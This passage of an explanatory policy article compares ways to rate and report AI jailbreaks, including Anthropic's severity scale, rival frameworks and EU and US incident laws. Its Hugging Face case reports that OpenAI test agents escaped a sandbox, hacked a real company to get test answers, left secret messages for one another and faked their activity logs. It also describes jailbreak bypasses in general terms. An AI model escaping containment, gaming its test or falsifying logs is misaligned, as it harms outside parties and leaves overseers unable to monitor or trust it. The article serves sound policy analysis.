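A worse problem is that the developer writes the policy. If failures are embarrassing, the easiest way to have fewer of them is to prohibit less. Virginia's attorney general makes a related allegation about Grok, that for its makers "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", and points to a "spicy mode" that they advertised. If a product is judged only against its maker's promises, a company that promises nothing cannot fail. The law sets a minimum for child abuse material that no company policy can override, but there is no such minimum for most of what chatbots refuse.

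Defenders of the strict view can answer the first two objections by asking only that every prohibited output be recorded, not that each one be announced, investigated or punished. Software that already scans conversations can easily log 860 entries a day. A regulator could ignore the individual entries and look for sudden rises in their number, or for one kind of request that keeps getting through.

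Recording failures helps only if companies do it properly. xAI sends reports of AI-generated abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. The center has said these reports almost always lack key information, and that more than 90% are useless as a result, according to Dupré. A company also has to detect a failure before it can log it, which for private chats means scanning what people write and make. Canada's commissioner asked for regular monitoring of this kind but said it should protect users' privacy, which will require some engineering work.

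A developer that doesn't count its failures has no basis for calling them isolated. From a single image on December 28, xAI couldn't have known whether its tool failed rarely or would undress almost anyone. It probably could have found out by trying the same request on a few dozen other photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample starts on December 29, so all of the roughly 3 million images in its estimate date from after the companies say they knew about the problem.

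## The view that severity decides

On the severity view, how much a bypass matters depends on how much danger it adds, and many add so little that treating them as emergencies wastes everyone's time. Rating bypasses by danger also helps a developer decide which to deal with first, which a log of every prohibited output doesn't do. Software products always contain some flaws, so for about two decades software companies have rated each one and tried to fix the worst first.

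The case for doing the same with chatbots is strong if nobody can eliminate bypasses. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals. But the proof doesn't show how dangerous a bypass will be or how long an attacker will have to look for it, which a severity scale tries to measure.

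### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, just after Fable 5 came back online. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means three, a critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a low-severity one.

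An assessor starts with capability gain, which is how far one successful use of the bypass takes an attacker beyond what they already have, including public resources such as vulnerability scanners and collections of attack code. The top score of 4 goes to a bypass that produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up real experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower. If the model lists fifty supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker needs the expertise the model was supposed to supply to tell which two.

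If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records the finding as CJS-0, no matter how many people know about the bypass or how easily it works.

Otherwise the assessor then considers breadth, the number of targets or kinds of attack a technique works for. A bypass that helps with only one vulnerability scores 0. Breadth matters partly because many attacks take several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to get an attacker through all of them.

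Ease of weaponization measures how much work it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. Anthropic distinguishes the skill this requires from hacking skill. Ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker has to know about handling language models, while capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows hacking. A bypass that takes a week of skilled prompting but produces attack code good enough for professionals would score high for gain and low for ease. A technique that needs many retries also scores lower for ease than one that works on the first or second try.

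The remaining axis, discoverability, measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique gets the top score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It can score 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, also describes an intermediate case, a technique that a red team (people who attack a system to test it) could find with standard effort.

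The score therefore depends partly on whether the finder makes the bypass public. A bypass reported privately can score lower than the same bypass posted online, even though the model is the same. That is a reasonable way to measure today's risk, but confidentiality only helps until somebody else finds the bypass. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5 within two days of its release, and the UK's AI Security Institute did it within hours. A discoverability score of 0 would have been optimistic in either case, even if the testers had kept their findings private.

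The assessor then adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level. Adding makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. Suppose an extra point of either capability gain or breadth triples the danger. A bypass with an extra point of each is then nine times as dangerous, and its total is two points higher. On a scale like this, a 0 for breadth only means breadth adds nothing, so a narrow bypass can still get a high rating. Capability gain needs its own stopping rule because otherwise a famous, easy and general trick for getting useless answers would score high enough to look serious.

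Mitchell reports that Anthropic's worked examples include a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack. It is rated CJS-4. An example of SQL injection (an attack that inserts database commands into an input such as a web form) is rated CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

A drawback of adding scores is that a high score on one axis can offset a low score on another. A public, easy and general bypass that gives attackers slightly more than they had can outscore a private, laborious one that produces expert-level attack code for a single target. Anthropic deals with this by treating the total as a floor, so the assessor may raise the final level but not lower it. The assessor may raise it if the output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. The level may also go up if the developer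 has no quick way to fix the bypass, or if the bypass becomes worse in combination with others that haven't been fixed.

The floor is a sensible protection against a company that wants to understate its score, but it protects only the total. If the company gives a bypass 0 for capability gain, the process ends and the floor is zero, so it can't prevent the understatement.

### A baseline that moves

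Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a huge number of programs use, which became public in December 2021. In its hypothetical example, someone bypasses a model's safeguards that month and the model finds the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have done this, so the capability gain is large. If the bypass worked only for this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth. But an assessor could still raise the level for an output like this, to critical if necessary.

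Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so if the same bypass gets the same answer today, the answer adds no capability and the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic explains that "the level changes because the baseline moved".

Amazon's finding would also score CJS-0 if weaker models can do the same, as Anthropic found in its retest. An assessor would then never reach the other axes, so the whole rating would depend on that one experiment. The scale at least makes clear which experiment an outsider should repeat.

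A safeguard failure can become less serious because a competitor has released a stronger model. Anthropic reasons that if many models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable find it and help fix it. Blocking the request would do little to stop an attacker, who could use another model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, similarly points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that today's advanced capabilities may become ordinary defensive practice.

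This works well for Log4Shell, because defenders also have the scanners and have had years to repair their systems. But the baseline can also rise because another company has released a powerful model with poor safeguards. The score then falls just as far, even though attackers have gained an ability and nobody has repaired anything. If several developers each excuse a bypass by pointing to the others' models, all their scores could fall while hospitals and water companies become less safe.

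Severity scales can disagree about a technique that bypasses every leading model. 0DIN, which pays researchers for AI bypasses, scores such a technique higher. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rating from 0 to 10 that depends on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the resulting answers are. On Anthropic's scale, an assessor could argue that the other bypassed models already offer the same help, and so rate the capability gain lower.

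A fairer rule would compare the bypassed model only with what attackers can get elsewhere without a bypass. Assessors could also date each score and name the tools they used for comparison. If a rating later fell, anyone could check whether defenders had caught up or a rival had been careless.

### What CVSS got wrong

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The basic CVSS score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit, including whether the attacker needs to log in first, with how much damage it could do to the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data. The score lets vendors, security teams and regulators discuss how serious a flaw is without all having to read the technical report. Anthropic uses the same names for its levels, from low to critical.

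CVSS handles time differently, though. Log4Shell got the maximum score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because the base score describes the flaw and doesn't reflect what has happened since.

Most of Resilient Cyber's complaints about CVSS come from what the basic score leaves out. It doesn't account for whether anyone is using the flaw in real attacks, whether attackers can reach the affected machine, or how much the owner depends on it. The newsletter cites research from the ACM, a society for computer scientists, which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone is equivalent to choosing them at random. CVSS has optional scores for some of these circumstances, but most organisations don't add their own.

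Security teams now use other measures as well. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses more than 1,400 kinds of data to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can help an organisation cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the repair work. But the estimate doesn't reflect whether the flaw is on a payroll server or a coffee machine. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has also stopped basing repair requirements for federal agencies on CVSS. It now uses a decision procedure called SSVC, which depends more on circumstances such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

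The CJS scale partly avoids this problem, because capability gain and discoverability depend on the world outside the model. But none of its axes measures whether anyone is misusing the bypass. This gap is surprising because a developer can search its own traffic for signs of misuse, which a company that sells ordinary software usually can't do.

The scale also doesn't cover what the bypassed model is connected to. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live systems by itself. The same technique might only embarrass a shop that runs the chatbot, but it could bring down a company that has given a model control of its servers. Anthropic can't know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to adjust the severity rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most didn't make this kind of adjustment with CVSS.

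### Other ways to grade a bypass

CNAS published its own proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Under the proposal, government officials would judge a bypass by its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth but extends beyond hacking, so a prompt that also unlocked answers about biological weapons would rate higher than one that worked only for cyberattacks. Unlocks is close to capability gain, and ranges from content that is mild or already available to help with severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the bypass. CNAS usefully distinguishes publishing a technique, which takes some skill to apply, from publishing a working prompt, which anyone can paste in.

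Anthropic's draft has no direct equivalent of depth, which is whether a bypass holds for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. The UK institute's bypass of Fable 5 became deeper when testers extended it from single exchanges to autonomous work. A bypass that lasts for only one exchange is much less useful to an attacker, because a serious cyberattack takes many exchanges. Anthropic's assessors could account for depth under capability gain or ease of weaponization, but they might not all do so in the same way.

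The industry's joint version followed in November, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Version 1.0 of the framework combines scores for capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls it a "CVSS-style rating system".

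| What the assessor judges | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many tasks it works for | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How much effort it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
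| How long a task it survives | No separate axis | Depth | No separate category |

The Forum's categories match Anthropic's almost exactly, but its announcement doesn't mention the CJS scale, so the Forum has not said that its framework replaces the draft. The framework will probably replace it in practice. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public affairs, endorsed the framework in the announcement, as did executives from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Anthropic has little reason to maintain a separate scale if its main competitors use this one.

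Amazon helped write the framework. Hart Rossman, a security executive at Amazon Web Services, said the industry previously had no agreed method for assessing the impact of a bypass. Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June had already shown that such a method was missing.

The Frontier Model Forum calls version 1.0 preliminary and is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. It also plans to test whether different assessors give the same bypass similar ratings. If one careful assessor rates a bypass low and another rates it high, a company and a government could both cite the framework and be no closer to agreement.

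### Who should give the score

Developers have an interest in low scores. Anthropic reviews the possible Fable 5 bypasses that outsiders submit, and the Forum's framework will rate its own members' models. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors that maintain their own scoring systems, and would prefer that an independent organization maintain the scale. Its first choice is OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes well-known lists of security risks and is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased.

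CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA probably knows more than any company about what attackers can already do, and an assessor needs that knowledge to judge capability gain. But CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the June restrictions, so a company in a dispute with that department might trust CAISI's score no more than officials trusted Anthropic's.

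Developers can reply that nobody can score a failure well without them. They know what the model can do with its safeguards off, and they can search their records to see how often a technique worked. That is a good reason for developers to supply the evidence, but they don't have to choose the score. A developer could publish its reasoning for each axis, with the comparison tests and the number of attempts, and let an outside assessor check it.

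Clear criteria also help. 0DIN lets its registered researchers run a model's answers through its tests to see whether they reach the threshold for a bounty, so researchers don't have to take the company's word for the result. Automatic tests have limits, though. 0DIN's anthrax test checks an answer for particular kinds of technical content. That can show that the answer contains something dangerous, but it is a poor way to tell whether the answer would help someone who already has a textbook.

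### Harm without a new capability

Anthropic and the Forum built their scales for cyberattacks. The idea also works fairly well for chemical and biological weapons, where the danger again comes from giving someone an ability they lacked. 0DIN's score originally covered methamphetamine, nerve agents, copying Harry Potter books and censorship about Tiananmen Square. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* explains that the company has since added subjects including fentanyl and anthrax, because attackers reuse the same technique for different kinds of harm.

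But suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager. The reply may give nobody a new ability or any information the teenager couldn't find elsewhere. An assessor applying the CJS rules would score capability gain as zero and end the assessment there. A fake nude picture of a classmate would also score zero if another app could have made it. Both would wrongly count as "informational".

Supporters of the severity view can answer that this is a reason to use different scales for different harms. A scale for self-harm could start with how directly the reply encouraged the user and whether the user had shown signs of danger. A scale for images could start with whether the person shown is real, whether they are a child and whether the tool posted the picture publicly. Discoverability would matter much less for self-harm, because a suicidal user is usually not looking for a way around the safeguards.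 Breadth would still be useful, because a chatbot that fails with one odd phrasing needs a smaller repair than one that fails whenever a conversation gets long.

This answer seems right, but ratings on separate scales can't be compared directly, because "high" on a cyber scale wouldn't mean the same thing as "high" on a self-harm scale. A company with one team of engineers and two problems would still have to decide which harm was worse, and it couldn't use any formula based on capability gain to do so.

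### Matching the response to the level

Ratings are only useful if people respond differently to different levels. The mildest response CNAS lists is to patch the bypass. A developer can also correct its safeguards more widely, limit access to users whose identity it has verified, or cut off public access. The government can help secure the systems that newly capable attackers are likely to target. CNAS wants stronger and faster responses to higher risks, but it doesn't specify which rating should lead to which response.

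The axes offer some guidance on how to respond. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a patch is usually enough for a narrow bypass, and companies can generally produce one once they know about the problem. A universal bypass probably needs broader changes to the safeguards, because blocking one wording may leave many similar ones. Identity checks suit work that both professionals and attackers want help with. Anthropic says it expects to block Fable 5 from helping with penetration testing and similar work until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

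Cutting off public access makes most sense when the capability gain is large, the working prompt is already circulating and the developer has no patch ready. The Commerce Department's order in June led to a public cutoff over a bypass that would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, though officials would no doubt have rated it higher. CNAS's proposal also leaves open whether a model should stay online while officials decide the rating, which was the most urgent disagreement that month.

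Fixed deadlines for each level would answer that question, but the history of CVSS is a reason for caution. For years the US government and much of the private sector set repair deadlines mainly by basic CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber warns that AI companies could repeat the mistake by working to satisfy a score while more dangerous problems wait. A deadline that officials could shorten when they saw signs of misuse would be safer than one based on the score alone.

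A developer can also hold a model back before anyone outside can try to bypass its safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause depends on how good the filters are overall rather than on how severe any one bypass is. It still fits the severity view, because the more capable a model is, the more an attacker gains from a bypass that reaches its most dangerous abilities. At some point, even a narrow bypass that takes weeks to find may be too serious to risk.

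## The view that harm decides, and the laws built on it

A severity rating estimates what people could do with a bypass, but on the harm view, a developer has nothing to report until someone is harmed or, in some versions, nearly harmed. Most governments that regulate AI incidents have adopted some form of this view, and far fewer laws reflect the other three. The harm view excludes most bypasses. For example, the main AI incident laws in Europe and the United States wouldn't have covered the bypass that led to the Fable 5 suspension, because there is no sign that it hurt anyone.

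### Why official definitions start from harm

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote one of the most influential definitions of an AI incident. It reviewed more than 30 standards, frameworks and laws, found that harm was central to how they defined incidents, and then set out its own definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024).

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms. These are injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and damage to a person's reputation counts as a violation of rights. A fake nude of a classmate would therefore probably be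 an incident, though it would score zero on a scale that starts with capability gain.

The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to one of these harms but hasn't. Near misses count as hazards. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to someone's health or something comparable, and several smaller incidents can together count as a serious one.

Harm is a sensible trigger for a legal duty. A death or a wrecked server leaves evidence outside the company, so a regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer to learn that something happened. People can also agree much more easily that a user is in hospital than that a bypass should be rated "high", which matters because a company that can be fined for not reporting needs to know in advance what it must report.

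But somebody still has to connect the harm to the chatbot. If a man takes an overdose after asking a chatbot about the dose, his doctors may never see the conversation, and the developer may never hear about the overdose. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents happened on the companies' own systems, where monitoring is easiest, and an injury in a user's home is much harder to detect.

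Definitions also differ on near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents, and so does the AI Incident Database, which accepts "near harm" events. Governments have mostly waited for harm to occur. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 countries that have no leading AI developer. They found that bans there target how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do.

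### Two reporting duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires reports only of "serious incidents". Under Article 3(49), these are incidents or malfunctions that cause one of these harms, even indirectly:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

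According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to build a reporting system. A regulator might read the clause on fundamental rights broadly enough to cover a tool that makes sexual images of real people, or narrowly enough to exclude most of what chatbots do.

Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten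 for a death. The Code allows 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Code deals fairly well with uncertainty about causes. A developer that reasonably suspects its model contributed to a death must report it, but can leave gaps in the first report if it says what is missing. The report must also include any related patterns the developer has noticed, such as data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about near misses, but only after a serious incident.

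Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They have up to two days to report a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days in most other cases. An ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system, although a hospital could use the same model in one. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

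### One definition in three US states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out four kinds of "critical safety incident" in its analysis of the bill:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
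- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, the second trigger wouldn't cover a chatbot-assisted chemical attack that killed 40 people and injured nobody else.

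The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, which resembles the score of zero for capability gain on Anthropic's severity scale. But the information has to be available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, so Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that weaker models could produce the same answers, wouldn't count.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered more. To satisfy opponents, lawmakers limited some categories to events that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

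A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can submit reports too, but they can't read the developers' reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

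New York and Illinois have copied California's definition. In New York, it replaced the RAISE Act's original wording. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that both states' laws take effect at the beginning of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. According to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, New York has set up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce its law.

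The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Developers there will report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats, with a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. An auditor might find a serious weakness that the incident rules don't cover.

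No equivalent federal law exists. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force announced in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force has put an official in charge of designing the process, but the practices federal agencies have published so far are voluntary.

Even the fourth trigger in the three states' shared definition does little to cover bypasses, because it applies when a model deceives its developer, and a bypass is something a user does. A universal bypass that gave the public expert help with cyberattacks would therefore not be reportable in any of the three states until the attacks had done enormous damage.

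### Duties that reach ordinary chatbot answers

Some older and narrower laws come closer to covering a single bad answer. Under a federal law, section 2258A of Title 18, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. Realistic AI-generated images can count. The duty doesn't depend on proof that anyone shared the image or that a child suffered as a result, so it is much closer to the strict view than to the harm view. But the law doesn't require companies to search for such images, and the center's complaints about xAI's reports show that a company can send many reports with very little useful information.

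SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Another, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Their operators must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of the procedure. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

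That yearly figure could be misleading as a measure of safety, because a chatbot that misses the warning signs and keeps chatting will have a lower count than one that notices every suicidal user and refers them all to a helpline. The law does let people injured by a violation sue, so a dangerous reply may reach a court without appearing in a report to the state.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas. The developer prohibits such answers, but the chatbot gives one. The user reads it and never does anything with it.

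In another case, a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. The user takes it and spends a week in intensive care.

In the last case, a tester finds a wording that reliably gets a model to write working attack code. The developer searches its records and finds no sign that anyone else has used that wording.

| Rule | Prohibited answer nobody used | Dangerous advice, then an injury | Reproducible bypass, no known victim |
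|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions (no duty to report) | Hazard, if it could plausibly have led to harm | Incident, probably a serious one | Hazard |
| EU Article 55 and the Code of Practice | No report | Report within 15 days | No report |
| EU Article 73, from December 2027 at the earliest | No report | Report only if the chatbot is part of a high-risk system | No report |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | No report | No report | No report |
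| US child abuse material law | Report only if the answer is an abuse image | No report | Report only the abuse images it produces |
| California companion-chatbot law | No report of the single event | No report of the single event | No report |

The EU and the American states would treat the overdose very differently. In the EU, a developer must report a single serious injury if it reasonably suspects that its model contributed. In California, one injury counts only if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control, and bad advice in an ordinary conversation involves neither. The family could still sue, but the developer wouldn't have to report the overdose to the Office of Emergency Services.

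The attack-code bypass is the most worrying case in the table because it will probably keep working until the developer fixes it. The developer knows about the bypass and could describe it in an afternoon, but none of these laws requires a report until somebody uses the code and does enough damage. By then the victims would probably have told the authorities themselves.

### The Hugging Face breach

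In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The breach is the best test so far of whether harm-based laws cover a serious failure, although no user had bypassed a safeguard.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it turned off the classifiers that normally block such work. It confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

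At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the four triggers clearly don't apply, because the breach killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth trigger concerns deception. Arnold and Llerena examine three conditions for it and consider it uncertain whether each was met.

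One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the August 10 hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Faking the logs that a developer uses to monitor its agents is very close to what the law describes.

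The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to bring it out. This condition is probably met, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking on set tasks, not to find out whether the agents would attack a real company or deceive their developer.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition is that the event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach did little financial damage and fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. The state's answer was reasonable on August 10, but later evidence makes it much easier to dispute.

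SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leadership had opposed SB 1047, but after the breach the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

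A company can also face legal trouble over an event it isn't required to report. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree on whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the duty unclear, because the breach arguably caused none of the harms listed in Article 3(49). The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's five-day deadline for such breaches supports that reading. But the guidance isn't binding, and a voluntary code can't add a new kind of harm to the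 Act.

Whether the Act applied at all is also disputed. MLex (2026) explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market. Testing in real-world conditions doesn't qualify for the exemption, but the Act doesn't specify what happens when a model escapes from a closed test into the real world. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. If the exemption applied, OpenAI would have had no duty to report however much damage the agents had done, which would be a strange result for a test run with the safety classifiers off.

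The Commission wanted more information than OpenAI first gave it. In November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but the Commission seems to have been at an earlier stage. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). A formal case might settle whether OpenAI's notification was compulsory.

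### The case for reporting near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, argues that the reporting of AI incidents shouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. The public learned of that year's AI break-ins from independent researchers, government testers, the companies responsible and the companies that were breached. Several governments already had reporting laws, but these didn't reliably lead to disclosure.

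The first of GovAI's seven recommendations is to make near misses reportable. GovAI also recommends that the reporting duty cover models during training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the most serious events. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows why independent investigation matters. OpenAI let outsiders study only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May, and the investigators agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

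Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that if developers have to report only mass deaths and enormous losses, governments will learn little they wouldn't have heard anyway. The current definition also requires a developer to know whether a model was deceptive, and whether it has become more dangerous, before anyone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. The events they suggest reporting include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures.

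Other dangerous industries already collect near misses systematically, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The laws have a related gap for harms spread thinly over many users. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act that found neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

But a near-miss rule might not be enough for chatbots. The Hugging Face agents broke into a company, so it is easy to see how the event could have gone worse. A tester who gets attack code out of a chatbot and deletes it was never going to attack anyone. That looks more like discovering a flaw than a near miss, and a developer could reasonably conclude that the rule didn't cover it. Arnold and Llerena's wording covers this case better, because a reproducible bypass shows that safety measures failed, whether or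 not it nearly caused harm.

### The case for a high bar

A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". The office, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, would have to read all the reports that companies sent.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. It warns that the quarterly risk summaries large developers must send the state could become "bureaucratic sludge that buries insights into true risks". The warning applies at least as well to reports of near misses, because almost any prohibited answer could have contributed to harm if the wrong person had received it. A developer that reported every such answer would send the state hundreds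 of nearly identical entries a day.

A wider duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If every bypass a company's own testers find leads to a government report, and perhaps to an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline, the company has a reason to test less. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. A government file of working bypasses would also be very attractive to hackers, so reports would have to leave out the text of the bypasses or the state would have to protect them unusually well.

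These are good reasons to limit a near-miss duty, but they don't justify waiting for 50 deaths. A severity threshold would eliminate most of the reports, since it would exclude harassing replies and answers that any search engine provides. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that companies could send less urgent reports in periodic batches, or send a short notice first and the details after the repair. They would keep the narrow categories for much more burdensome duties. The report that SB 53 requires has only four parts, and very few companies train models large enough to fall under the law, so the burden of reporting a serious bypass would be small.

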